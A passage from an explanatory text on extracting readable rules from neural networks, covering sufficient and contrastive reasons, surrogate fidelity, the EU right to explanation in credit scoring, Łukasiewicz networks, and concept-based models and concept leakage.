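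Hempel and Oppenheim thought that a law could itself be explained by deducing it from a more comprehensive one. "No arrears and a home, so approve" follows from "at least 2 of 3", which follows from the unit's weights and bias. Rules about the finished network cannot explain why the weights have those values, because that depends on the training examples. MYCIN's students met a similar limit with Rule 037.

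### How often tree paths are redundant

Redundant conditions were common when Izza and colleagues tested trees from two learning programs on 67 public datasets. Interpretable AI is a commercial program designed to produce readable trees, which they limited to a depth of six tests. ITI is an older program whose trees tend to be deeper. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees contained at least one redundant feature. The table shows some of the results for Interpretable AI. The last column is an average over only the paths with a redundant feature.

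| Dataset | Paths | Redundant paths | Share of possible inputs on redundant paths | Redundant features in those paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car acceptability | 22 | 86% | 89% | 45% |
| Lending | 23 | 73% | 80% | 25% |
| Census income | 42 | 33% | 25% | 25% |
| Recidivism | 53 | 28% | 22% | 18% |
| Letter recognition | 64 | 1% | 0% | 20% |

In the lending tree, nearly three quarters of the paths include at least one condition that makes no difference to an applicant's result. The fourth column counts every possible combination of values once, including combinations that may never occur, so it does not show how many real applicants would be affected.

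Small, carefully optimised trees have the same problem. One program designed to find the best small tree produced a tree for noughts and crosses with a path of five conditions about which squares contain an X. Two of those conditions, an X in each right-hand corner, are enough to determine the output. All 24 example trees that Izza and colleagues collected from textbooks and papers also had at least one path with a redundant condition.

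The reduction can be large in very deep trees. In a tree for thyroid disease, a path with 40 tests shrank to five or six features. Part of this difference comes from the way features are counted, because deep trees often test the same feature several times with different cut-offs, and a count of features includes it only once.

Better learning programs can't eliminate all redundancy. Suppose a lender declines anyone with at least one of ten warning signs. Any tree for this policy has to test the signs in some order, and an applicant who has only the last one reaches "decline" by a path with ten conditions. Nine of them are the absence of the other signs, but her minimal sufficient reason is the one sign she has. Izza and colleagues prove this for any number of conditions, so a path can be any number of times longer than the reason.

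They conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if that means giving short explanations. That seems too harsh, because their own algorithms can remove the redundant conditions from a whole tree in seconds. But the objection is fair when someone presents the raw path as the reason for an output. It also applies to some rule lists, including Lal and Mithal's, where the fixed order of the features can leave several redundant conditions in a rule.

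### Reasons that hold most of the time

A sufficient reason must hold for every combination of the other inputs, however unlikely. Arenas and colleagues report the objection that this is too rigid for practical use, and Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, writes that such reasons are usually too big. One response is to require only that the output stays the same for at least a share δ of the inputs that match the reason, where δ = 1 gives the original definition.

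If we fix only "no arrears" for the applicant who meets all three conditions, income and home ownership can combine in four ways, and the unit approves three of them. "No arrears" is therefore a sufficient reason with δ = 0.75. The Anchors rules in Cau and Spano's experiment were of this general kind.

The shorter reason is less reliable, because one in four of the combinations it covers leads to a rejection. An applicant with no arrears, no stable income and no home could point to the same reason and ask why the unit declined her. The 75% figure assumes that all the combinations are equally likely. If most applicants without arrears own a home, the reason is more reliable than that.

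Finding a minimal reason also becomes harder. Arenas and colleagues give an example of a tree with three inputs. Dropping any single value from the full input pushes the share below 5/8, but dropping all three gives a share of exactly 5/8. A program that drops one value at a time would stop at the full input and miss the smaller set.

### Why refused rather than approved?

Some participants in Cau and Spano's loan study complained that the rules came without reasons, although each rule stated conditions that almost guaranteed the output. They may have wanted to know why the model gave that output rather than another. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey of research from philosophy and the social sciences, Tim Miller argues that people usually want this kind of contrastive explanation, even if they don't mention the alternative. A refused applicant, for example, wants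 to know why the lender refused her rather than approving her.

Barceló and colleagues illustrate three kinds of explanation with a journal that uses a program to reject papers. The editor could describe a change that would flip the decision, telling an author that a better motivation and at least two fewer formulas would have been enough for acceptance. The editor could also give a sufficient reason by saying that the program rejects any paper with more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points. Or the editor could give the odds by saying that the journal accepts only one in 20 papers that don't cite any paper it has published.

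An author who receives the second answer might enlarge the font and resubmit. That removes the stated reason, but the program may still reject the paper on other grounds. The same can happen with the lender. An applicant with arrears, no stable income and no home could receive "no stable income and arrears" as a minimal sufficient reason for her rejection. If she then clears her arrears, she meets only one of the three conditions, and the unit declines her again.

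A contrastive explanation, in the formal sense that Izza and colleagues use, is a set of features *Y* such that

*M*(*z*) ≠ *M*(*x*) for some input *z* that differs from *x* only on features in *Y*,

provided that no smaller part of *Y* would do. The definition of a sufficient reason says "for every input", while this one requires only a single input with a different output. The table compares the two for four applicants.

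| Applicant | Output | Minimal sufficient reasons | Smallest changes that flip the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable income, no arrears, home | approve | any two of the three | lose any two |
| No stable income, no arrears, home | approve | no arrears and home | fall into arrears, or lose the home |
| Stable income, arrears, no home | decline | arrears and no home | clear the arrears, or buy a home |
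| No stable income, arrears, no home | decline | any two of the three | gain any two |

The two kinds of explanation are related because a sufficient reason must include at least one feature from every set of changes that flips the output. If it left out one of these sets entirely, making those changes would flip the output while every value in the reason stayed the same. We can therefore calculate all the explanations of one kind from a complete list of the other. For the third applicant, changing either "arrears" or "home" alone flips the output, so a sufficient reason must include both.

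Rules can supply the contrast, but the useful ones are those that do *not* cover the applicant. The third applicant in the table meets none of the three approval rules, so the default rule "otherwise decline" applies to her. That rule is true but contains no condition. To find out what would have changed the decision, we list what she lacks under each approval rule. Under "income and no arrears" she lacks only a clean payment record, and under "income and a home" she lacks only a home. Under "no arrears and a home" she lacks both, but we can ignore this rule because either one alone would have been enough.

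This works only as well as the rules for the other output. If the lender's list left out the rule about income and a home, the officer would correctly tell her to clear her arrears but would not know that buying a home would also have worked. A tree avoids this gap because it covers every input. Izza and colleagues show that each minimal change corresponds to one of the paths with a different output, so there are never more minimal changes than such paths. With numerical inputs, the path also gives the target, such as an income above a certain cut-off.

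The formal definition still leaves out some of what people mean by a contrast. If the lender can approve an application, decline it or refer it to a human, someone who asks "why declined rather than approved?" wants a change that leads to approval, but the definition also accepts one that leads to a referral. Barceló and colleagues measure a change by the number of features it alters, so buying a house can count as the same size of change as paying off one overdue bill. A change in the applicant's age may flip the output but is useless to her as advice. As with sufficient reasons, someone who knows her situation has to choose among the changes.

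### Reasons taken from a surrogate

The definitions of sufficient and contrastive reasons refer to a particular model *M*. If *M* is a surrogate, the reason explains the surrogate's output and may not explain the network's.

Suppose the loan unit is described by the surrogate "if no arrears, approve; otherwise decline". The surrogate agrees with the unit on six of the eight combinations. For an applicant who meets all three conditions, both approve, and the surrogate's minimal sufficient reason is "no arrears". But "no arrears" is not a sufficient reason for the unit, which declines people without arrears if they have neither a stable income nor a home. The surrogate also implies that arrears would have cost the applicant the loan, but the unit would still have approved her because of her income and home.

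A sufficient reason for the surrogate's output is also sufficient for the network's if the two agree on every input the reason covers. One disagreement breaks the guarantee. With 30 yes-or-no inputs, a reason with three conditions covers 2²⁷ inputs, or about 134 million, so high fidelity on a few thousand test cases cannot establish that the two agree on all of them. The rule about income that matched a postcode-based network on every past record fails this requirement, because the network would decline an applicant with a high income and the wrong postcode.

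EC-DT and Lal and Mithal's full rule lists meet this standard, and so do Thrun's rules, because his proofs establish what a sufficient reason requires. The reason may still not be minimal for the network, because Thrun's proofs did not show that every condition was necessary. Johansson and colleagues' intervals are a weaker substitute, since a rule with an interval close to 100% gives a reason that probably holds most of the time. A program can also compute reasons from the network itself, without a surrogate, but this takes a great deal of computation for large networks.

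Contrastive explanations are much easier to check. If the surrogate implies that an applicant would get the loan by clearing her arrears, the lender can run the altered application through the network once to see whether the change works. The run does not show that the change is the smallest possible, or that the surrogate has found all the alternatives, but the applicant at least receives true advice. This is a good reason to prefer contrastive explanations when the rules are only approximately faithful.

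### What European law requires

In the European Union, some people have a legal right to an explanation of a single automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered one such decision in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, known as CK, a contract for €10 a month because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring firm, that rated her as not creditworthy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

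The firm told CK that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. Its information also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment that had lost her the contract. An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check the result.

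The Court of Justice ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, and the complexity of the system does not excuse the firm from explaining it. The explanation is meant to help people understand the reasons for a decision so that they can contest it. The judges suggested that the court in Vienna could accept an account of the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result. Such an account is close to a contrastive explanation.

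Trade secrets do not automatically remove the right. If a firm thinks an explanation would reveal one, it has to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

The judgment does not discuss extracted rules, but a long rule list would very probably fail its standard. Sending an applicant all 12,802 of Lal and Mithal's income rules would be no more concise than describing every step of the calculation. The one rule that covers her is short enough, but if it comes from a surrogate, it may not be the procedure "actually applied", and if it is a raw tree path, it may list conditions that made no difference.

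A minimal sufficient reason can leave out too much. The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises the duty as letting people understand which of their data the system used and how. For the applicant with a stable income, arrears and no home, the minimal reason is "arrears and no home". This omits her income, which the unit also used and which counted in her favour. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, a legal commentary on the judgment, suggests the explanation arguably includes how the system turns raw data into features and those features into a score. On that reading, even a correct statement of what would have changed the result might not be enough.

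For the loan unit, the lender could explain the decision in a three-sentence letter. It would tell the applicant that it considered her income, payment record and home ownership, and that two favourable answers out of three are enough. It would add that she had one, and that either clearing her arrears or owning a home would have led to approval. A lender whose rules came from a surrogate could still tell her which changes would have led to approval, after running the network on both altered applications. To claim that two out of three are enough, it would need a proof or a check of all eight combinations.

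## Networks built so that their output reads as a formula

The lender would not need such proof if its network itself computed a readable formula. Hybrid networks are meant to satisfy premise 1 by design instead of by measurement, which would also answer Rudin's objection to surrogates.

### The move towards hybrids

Of the 273 studies that Stan and colleagues reviewed, 123 built hybrids. Injection, the review's name for supplying rules during training, usually gives a weaker guarantee. It typically means minimising

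prediction error + λ × violation of the rules

where λ sets how much the rules count. A large λ discourages violations without excluding them, so the finished network may still break the rules. The table shows how the balance between the approaches has changed.

| Period | Extraction | Injection | Hybrids | Hybrids' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | 7 | 11 | 8 | 31% |
| 2020–2022 | 37 | 18 | 46 | 46% |
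| 2023–June 2025 | 35 | 42 | 69 | 47% |

The review describes a shift after 2020 from explaining finished networks to "explainability by-design". Hybrids became the largest group, but their share has barely changed since 2022. Injection has grown more recently, more than doubling while extraction levelled off. Few of the reviewed studies involve people, so the argument for hybrids depends mainly on the form of their output.

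### A logic that units can compute

Łukasiewicz networks take the hybrid idea furthest, because the network itself becomes the formula. In the logic they use, a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1, and the connectives are simple arithmetic:

- not *x* = 1 − *x*
- *x* and *y* = max(0, *x* + *y* − 1)
- *x* or *y* = min(1, *x* + *y*)
- if *x* then *y* = min(1, 1 − *x* + *y*)

When *x* and *y* are 0 or 1, these give the same results as ordinary logic. For values in between, the results can be surprising. If *x* is true to degree 0.7 and *y* to degree 0.8, "*x* and *y*" is true to degree 0.5. If both are true to degree 0.5, "*x* and *y*" is completely false and "*x* or *y*" is completely true.

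A unit in such a network adds up its weighted inputs and its bias as usual, then cuts the total off at 0 and 1:

activation = min(1, max(0, total))

Suppose a unit has two inputs, each with a weight of +1. With a bias of −1, the total is *x* + *y* − 1. This cannot exceed 1, so only the lower cut-off matters. The activation is max(0, *x* + *y* − 1), which represents "*x* and *y*". With a bias of 0, the total is *x* + *y*, which cannot fall below 0, so only the upper cut-off matters. The activation is then min(1, *x* + *y*), which represents "*x* or *y*".

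A weight of −1 negates an input. A unit with *p* weights of +1 and *n* weights of −1 computes "and" if its bias is 1 − *p*, and "or" if its bias is *n*. If every unit fits one of these patterns, we can write a formula for each unit in the first layer, substitute these into the formulas for the next layer, and continue to the output. Evaluating the resulting formula gives the same answer as running the network.

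Leandro (2016), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction using Łukasiewicz Logics*, turned this correspondence into a method for extracting formulas from networks whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1. But some units with such weights, including one for the loan rule, fit neither pattern. If each of the three conditions has a weight of +1 and the bias is −1, an applicant who meets two conditions gets a total of 1 and one who meets a single condition gets 0, so the unit computes "at least 2 of 3". With the same weights, "and" would need a bias of −2 and "or" a bias of 0.

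For such a unit, Leandro's method tries chains of two-input units and keeps the closest match. One chain for the loan unit is "owns a home, or has both a stable income and no arrears". It is right for seven of the eight combinations, but it wrongly approves a homeowner who has arrears and no stable income. Leandro works through a unit that differs only in having a negated input, and finds that each candidate formula is 87.5% accurate, also seven out of eight.

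This error arises because the method's chains use each input only once. The logic can express the loan unit exactly, as "stable income and no arrears, or a home and either of the other two", but the method cannot find that formula. A theorem McNaughton proved in 1951 implies that every unit with whole-number weights and bias has an exact formula, although the formula may be long.

### Driving the weights to whole numbers

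Ordinary training produces fractional weights such as 0.83, but a formula of this kind needs whole numbers. Leandro calls moving the weights to whole numbers crystallization. In the original version, every training step ends by applying a function that moves each weight towards the nearest whole number. Applied twice, the function takes a weight of 0.9 to 0.976 and then 0.999, and a weight of 0.2 to 0.095 and then 0.022. The final step rounds any remaining fractions. The formula therefore describes the rounded network, so a lender who wanted an exact explanation would have to use that network to make its decisions.

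Leandro's 2026 paper, *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, compares three ways of getting to whole numbers:

- Levenberg–Marquardt training, a fast method for small networks, uses the gradual pull. It succeeds only if training arrives at a solution close to whole numbers.
- Straight-through estimation keeps a fractional weight behind each rounded one. The network computes with the rounded weights, and training adjusts the fractional ones. A weight counts as +1 above ⅓, as −1 below −⅓ and as 0 in between.
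- Proximal regularization adds a penalty of *w*²(1 − *w*²) for each weight *w*, which disappears when *w* is −1, 0 or 1. A second penalty favours weights of 0, to keep the formula short.

The last two methods always end with whole numbers. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs on each of six benchmarks, and the number of runs in which the first method succeeded.

| Task | Levenberg–Marquardt | Straight-through | Proximal | Levenberg–Marquardt runs that reached whole numbers |
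|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 66.8% | 66.5% | 66.0% | 6 of 10 |
| Heart disease | 57.0% | 60.7% | 60.0% | 9 of 10 |
| MONK-1 | 56.5% | 60.0% | 55.8% | 7 of 10 |
| MONK-2 | 63.1% | 70.4% | 67.1% | 7 of 10 |
| MONK-3 | 71.4% | 63.2% | 47.2% | 10 of 10 |
| Breast cancer | 63.2% (before rounding) | 57.2% | 63.2% | 0 of 10 |

These accuracies are low. The MONK's problems are artificial tests from 1991, and *The MONK's Problems* (Thrun, Bala and colleagues, 1991) reports that a conventional network scored 100%, 100% and 93.1% on them. The best averages for Łukasiewicz networks are 60.0%, 70.4% and 71.4%. On MONK-2, always answering "no" would score 67.1%. The comparison is a little unfair, because experts ran the 1991 tests with methods they favoured, while the 2026 figures average over good and bad runs. Still, the gaps are far larger than the "few points" of accuracy that Stan and colleagues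 say some hybrids lose on real-world data.

On heart disease, no method averaged more than 60.7%, while TREPAN's tree, which approximates a conventional network, reached 81.8%. A doctor would probably learn more from an approximate description of a good network than from an exact description of a poor one.

The proximal method shows that an exact formula can explain very little. On five of the six tasks, all ten runs had the same accuracy because the second penalty had removed so many weights that the network gave the same output for every input. The formula for such a network is exact and very short, but it doesn't explain why one patient differs from another.

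The paper nevertheless highlights a heart disease formula from the proximal method, with an accuracy of 85.0% on new patients. This formula cannot come from the ten runs in the table, which all scored 60.0%, so it is hard to know how typical it is. It does show how a formula can help explain a single output. It predicts disease unless a patient has every sign on at least one of two lists. The first list is low resting blood pressure, no abnormal change in the heart's electrical signal during exercise, and no narrowed vessels. The second is a high maximum heart rate, no narrowed vessels, and chest pain of a type other than "asymptomatic".

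For one healthy patient, the first list is true to degree 0.73 and the second to degree 0.79. They fail to degrees 0.27 and 0.21, which add up to less than 1, so the disease score is 0. For a patient with the highest value for narrowed vessels, both lists are true to degree 0, so the disease score is 1. According to the paper, any reader who knows the definition of "and" can check this arithmetic. Understanding it is harder, because "and" no longer has its everyday meaning. If both lists failed to degree 0.5, the score would be 0, although most people would take two half-failed lists as at least some sign of disease.

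### What residual connections guarantee

The original method worked only for networks with few layers. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* adds residual connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the layer's output. A merging unit combines the two, giving each a weight of +1. As shown above, this unit computes "and" if its bias is −1 and "or" if its bias is 0. Any other whole-number bias makes its output constant. The paper proves that this holds whatever the bypassed layer has learned.

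Residual connections also seem to make training easier. On the heart disease data, Levenberg–Marquardt training reached whole numbers in nine of ten runs with residual connections and in none without them.

The guarantee covers only the merging units. Suppose one of them computes "A and no arrears", where A comes from a layer that combines thirty figures from an applicant's bank statements. The "and" is exact, but the applicant still does not know what A means without reading the units in that layer, which may fit neither the "and" nor the "or" pattern. According to the paper, only one formula in its experiments needed no approximation, although every unit in the heart disease formula also passes the test.

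Units that fit neither pattern may be more common in accurate networks. In Leandro's earlier work on telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, they became more frequent as the required accuracy rose. Leandro obtained a short formula that was 98.9% accurate and, with a stricter target, a longer one that was 99.2% accurate. One network that reached 100% contained three such units, which the method could only approximate.

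### An exact formula with half the rule

The one formula that needed no approximation comes from MONK-3. The MONK's problems concern imaginary robots with six features: head shape, body shape, whether they smile, what they hold, jacket colour, and whether they wear a tie. There are 432 possible robots. Thrun and colleagues give the rule that programs have to learn in MONK-3. A robot belongs to the class if

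(its jacket is green and it holds a sword) or (its jacket is not blue and its body is not an octagon).

In one run, the Łukasiewicz network produced the formula "not (body shape or jacket colour)" and classified 97.2% of the robots correctly. The formula includes the features but not their values. If "body shape" stands for an octagonal body and "jacket colour" for a blue jacket, the formula is true of every robot that has neither, which is the second half of the target rule.

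The accuracy confirms this reading. Leaving out the first half of the rule changes the classification only of robots with a green jacket, a sword and an octagonal body. There are 12 of them, one for each combination of three head shapes, smiling or not, and tie or no tie. A program that gets only these wrong is right about 420 of the 432 robots, or 97.2%.

The formula contains only half of the target rule, and wrong labels cannot explain the 2.8% of robots it misclassifies, because the test used correct labels for all 432. Only the training data had wrong labels, in about 5% of its 122 examples. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* nevertheless says that the formula correctly captures the rule and attributes the errors to wrong labels. Thrun and colleagues also report that one rule-learning program found the same half of the rule and also scored 97.2%, while another, designed for data with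 errors, found both halves and scored 100%.

The formula can describe the network exactly and still be an incomplete rule about robots. When the network rejects an octagonal robot with a green jacket and a sword, the formula correctly gives the octagonal body as the reason. The rejection is wrong, and anyone who knows the target rule can see from the formula what the network failed to learn. This is what Zhou wanted from rule extraction *for* neural networks. But someone who took the formula as a discovery about robots would be misled, and its perfect fidelity to the network would not reveal the error.

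Accuracy on MONK-3 averaged only 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, so the network that scored 97.2% was one of the better ones. Other runs must have produced different networks, and an exact formula for any of them would be just as faithful to its network. Fidelity therefore does not help in choosing which of several conflicting formulas describes the world correctly.

### Rules over detected concepts

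Readers can understand a formula about body shape because its inputs already have names. But a photograph consists of pixels, and a rule about the brightness of pixel 4,017 would mean nothing to a reader. Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoid this problem by dividing the network in two. The first part detects concepts, which are properties that people have names for, such as "has wings", and the second part computes the output from those concepts alone.

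For a single output, a reader can see which concepts the model detected. If the second part is a decision tree or a set of rules, she can also see how those concepts led to the output. She can correct a concept that the model got wrong and run the second part again. But someone usually has to label the concepts in the training examples, and the model can't use anything in the picture that isn't on the list of concepts.

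This restriction can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (2023), Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues describe how researchers later tried to recover the lost accuracy by representing each concept with an embedding (a list of numbers) as well as a single degree of truth. The embedding for "yellow" might begin with 2.3, 0.3 and −3.5. It can carry extra information about the picture, but its individual numbers have no clear meaning. A decision tree that tests whether the third number for "yellow" is below −3 therefore explains nothing, even though it has the form of a rule.

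Logic Explained Networks, which Ciravegna and colleagues presented in 2023, also compute their output from named concepts. Training pushes the network to use only a few concepts for each class. A program then records which combinations of those concepts lead to which output and joins them into a formula. For a single output, the explanation is the combination that applies, such as "yellow and not round". The network may lose accuracy by relying on fewer concepts. The formula is also a simplified record of what the network does, so the two can give different outputs, and researchers have to measure fidelity again.

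The Deep Concept Reasoner, the model that Barbiero and colleagues propose, tries to use the information in the embeddings without putting their numbers into the rules. It writes a new rule for each case:

1. For each concept, a small neural network reads the embedding and decides whether the concept is relevant.
2. A second small network decides whether the concept should appear as it is or with a "not".
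3. The model joins the relevant concepts with "and" and evaluates the rule on their degrees of truth. The result is the output.

Suppose a model has to recognise a banana from the concepts "soft", "round" and "yellow". The first network drops "soft", since bananas may be soft or hard, and the second puts a "not" before "round", so the rule becomes "not round and yellow". In this model, "and" takes the lower of two degrees instead of using Łukasiewicz's definition. If "round" has degree 0.1 and "yellow" 0.9, "not round" has degree 0.9 and so does "banana".

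The Deep Concept Reasoner added two handwritten digits correctly 97.4% of the time, compared with 97.2% to 98.0% for four hybrids that were given the rules of addition in advance. It learned without them that a sum of 17 needs a 9 and an 8. On a measure of how well a model separates the classes, it scored up to about 25% higher than readable models that used only degrees of truth.

The model's rules also helped to explain mistakes. In an artificial task with a known rule, the model's rule was correct but its answer for one example differed from the label, which turned out to be wrong. In another task, a reader could compare the rule with the true concepts and see that the errors came from wrongly detected concepts.

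### Whether the rule or a neural part decides

A simple test for any hybrid is whether a reader can work out the output from the formula and the values of its terms alone. It also matters whether the same formula applies to the next case.

| Design | What computes the output | Can a reader work it out from the formula? |
|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz network with only readable units | the formula | yes, for every input |
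| Concept bottleneck model with fixed rules | the rules | yes, from the detected concepts |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | a rule that neural networks write for the case | yes, for that case only |
| Logic Explained Network | a neural network | only where the formula matches the network |

The Deep Concept Reasoner is the hardest to classify. The rule produces the output, but neural networks choose the rule, and that choice can determine the output. For example, two fruits might both be yellow and not round. For the first, the networks produce the rule "not round and yellow", which is true, so the output is "banana". For the second, they produce "round and yellow", which is false, so the output is "not a banana". Each output follows correctly from its rule, but the rules differ because the fruits have different embeddings, which appear in neither rule.

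The experiments suggest that this happens in practice. Two of the tasks were set up so that the embeddings contained information that the degrees of truth lacked. One used pictures of faces, with partly different concepts for training and testing, and the ordinary readable models did little better than guess on it. Barbiero and colleagues attribute the Deep Concept Reasoner's success to the extra information in the embeddings. Since the model's rules use only degrees of truth, that information can have affected the output only by changing which rule the model produced.

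"Not round and yellow" is not a sufficient reason in the sense defined earlier, because another fruit with the same values may get a different rule and a different output. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that the model's global behaviour may not be directly interpretable, and they approximate it by joining the rules from all the training cases with "or". On simple tasks with known rules, this worries me less in practice than in principle, since the rules they list match the true ones almost perfectly.

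In other hybrids, the rules have even less influence on the output. *CLMN* (2025), a language model built around concepts, uses a similar pair of networks to judge each concept's relevance and direction. Its rule layer can make predictions but, according to the paper, would probably classify poorly on its own because it does not make full use of the model's feature vectors. Barbiero and colleagues make a related criticism of several older hybrids, including the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner and Neural Logic Machines. These use symbols to represent a problem, but an unreadable neural component still takes part in the decision.

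Rules that only accompany a hybrid model's output need the same fidelity tests as a surrogate model. If a fixed rule produces the output, the step from concepts to output doesn't need those tests. The earlier step, in which a neural network detects concepts such as wings in a picture, is no easier to interpret.

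## Whether the terms in the rules mean what they say

Premise 4 is hardly in doubt for a loan form, but a rule about a photograph has to refer to something the network detects, and somebody has to name it. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) gives an example in which a picture shows a bathroom if unit 54 is on and unit 3 is off, apart from some exceptions. It then replaces the unit numbers with "bathtub" and "bed". Swapping the two names by mistake would not change the rule's outputs, so measuring fidelity cannot reveal a wrong name.

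### Naming detectors by hand

Many image networks are convolutional, which means they slide small grids of weights, called kernels, across the picture. Each kernel produces a map of activations, which are high where the picture matches the kernel's pattern. In the last convolutional layer, many kernels respond to recognisable things such as cars or trees, so researchers use them as the conditions of rules.

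Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020), in *ERIC*, built such rules in four steps:

1. Run the training pictures through the network and, for each picture, add up the sizes of the activations in each kernel's map.
2. Count a kernel as "on" for a picture if this total is above the kernel's average over all training pictures, and otherwise as "off".
3. Learn a decision tree that predicts the network's output from the kernels that are on, and write each path as a rule.
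4. For each kernel in the rules, look at the ten pictures that activate it most and choose a word for what they have in common.

They tested the method on networks that distinguished three kinds of road scene, using ten combinations drawn from desert road, driveway, forest road, highway and street. The last convolutional layer had 512 kernels. The method produced 25 to 36 rules per network, with 127 to 197 conditions in total. On new pictures, the rules were on average 9.5 percentage points less accurate than the networks, but the gap ranged from 0.1 to 21.3 points.

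Some kernels were easy to name, such as one that responded to crowds and another that responded to cars. A third responded to pictures with something in the middle, which was a car in two cases, a lake in one and planks of wood in another. Townsend and colleagues called this kernel "TreesMisc" for want of a better name, and suggest that some kernels may detect regularities that people have not yet named.

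Even a sensible name can mislead. In one of their mistakes, a rule classified a forest road as a desert road because there was grass but no tree trunk, no tree tops and no "TreesMisc". The picture did contain trees, though perhaps too few to activate the kernels. Under step 2, "no tree tops" means only that the kernel responded no more strongly than its average, but a reader would naturally take it to mean that the picture had none.

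### Automatic naming

NeSyFOLD names its kernels automatically, using pictures in which people have labelled every pixel with the object it belongs to. The program takes the ten pictures that activate a kernel most and measures how much of the active region each object fills. If cabinets score 0.5, doors 0.4 and drawers 0.1, and the program includes every object within 0.1 of the highest score, it names the kernel "cabinets1 door1". The digits distinguish kernels whose names share a word.

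The rules then replace the layers after the kernels and produce the output. *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2025) extended the approach to vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and let every patch influence every other. These networks have no kernels to name, so the new method, NeSyViT, replaces the final layer with 128 units. It trains them so that few are on at once, each is close to 0 or 1, and pictures of the same class produce similar patterns.

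The table gives accuracy on new pictures, with the total number of conditions in brackets. The NeSyFOLD figures are for networks trained to use only a few kernels for each class.

| Task | Convolutional network | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | Vision transformer | NeSyViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 97% | 89% (52) | 92% (12) | 99% | 100% (2) |
| 3 kinds of room | 94% | 81% (118) | 86% (16) | 98% | 99% (3) |
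| 5 kinds of room | 85% | 63% (171) | 67% (30) | 90% | 98% (5) |
| 10 kinds of room | 70% | 36% (208) | 44% (65) | 76% | 94% (14) |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 73% (626) | 85% (99) | 99% | 98% (51) |

With ten kinds of room, NeSyFOLD's rules agreed with the original network on only 49% of pictures, so they hardly describe it. NeSyViT's rules are much shorter, and they are usually more accurate than the ordinary transformer. They satisfy premises 1 and 2 very well, because they compute the output and anyone can read them.

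Their names are much less reliable. For bedrooms, bathrooms and kitchens, NeSyViT produced three rules, which apply in order:

- If there is a bed, it is a bedroom.
- Otherwise, if there is no "water cooler, tray, refrigerator, range", it is a bathroom.
- Otherwise, if there is a refrigerator, it is a kitchen.

Padalkar and Gupta looked at the pictures that activated each of the three units most. The "bed" unit responded consistently to beds, but the other two responded to mixed features, and Padalkar and Gupta acknowledge that some of the names can mislead. The names of those two units both include "refrigerator", so a reader could easily mistake them for the same detector.

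NeSyViT had as many rules as classes, whether there were two, ten or 43, and its training encourages each unit to respond mainly to pictures of one class. A unit called "refrigerator" could therefore have become a kitchen detector. The rule "if there is a refrigerator, it is a kitchen" would then mean "if it looks like a kitchen, it is a kitchen", which would not explain the output.

Padalkar, Wang and Gupta checked NeSyFOLD's names, but not very strictly. For pictures that the rules classified correctly, a person looked at the region that activated each kernel and counted the name as right if at least one object in it was visible. Names with more objects therefore scored better. The check also covered only active kernels, so it did not test what "no bed" means. Units that help encode several properties are hard to name in any case, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* explains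 that they are common because networks often represent more features than they have units.

### Concept leakage

A detector can respond to the right object and still pass on more than its name suggests. This can happen even in concept bottleneck models, which compute their output from named concepts alone, because their detectors usually give a degree between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. Suppose the degree for "wing" is about 0.91 in pictures of gulls and 0.97 in pictures of ravens. To a reader, both mean that the bird has wings, but the later layers can use the difference to tell the birds apart. Researchers call this concept leakage. If the explanation for "gull" mentions wings, the reader will think of wings in general, although the output depended on the exact degree.

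*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates leakage with artificial data in which the concepts are unrelated to the right answer. A model that used only the concepts could only guess, and would be right about half the time. A model given degrees as inputs was highly accurate, so the degrees must have carried other information. Rounding them to yes or no reduced accuracy to about 50%.

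*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (November 2026) applies the same idea to ordinary photographs, shuffling the concept information so that the names no longer fit the pictures. With ten classes of picture, a model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then be right only 10% of the time, and any accuracy above that is leakage. One existing design leaked strongly because its final layer predicted the class from continuous activations. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage.

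Leakage can also be measured without shuffling. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines it as

leakage = max(accuracy of the model − best possible accuracy from the true concepts, 0)

If the true concepts allow at most 80% accuracy and a model reaches 88%, the leakage is 8 percentage points. This measure fails when the concepts completely determine the answer, because they then allow 100% accuracy, which no model can exceed. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) instead uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A concept leaks if its detected version has more mutual information with the answer, or with the other concepts, than its true version does.

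Leakage matters in practice when someone corrects a model. A birdwatcher who sees that the detector has missed a wing might set "wing" to 1, expecting a better answer. But this also erases any other information the number carried, which can make the output worse, as *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* warns.

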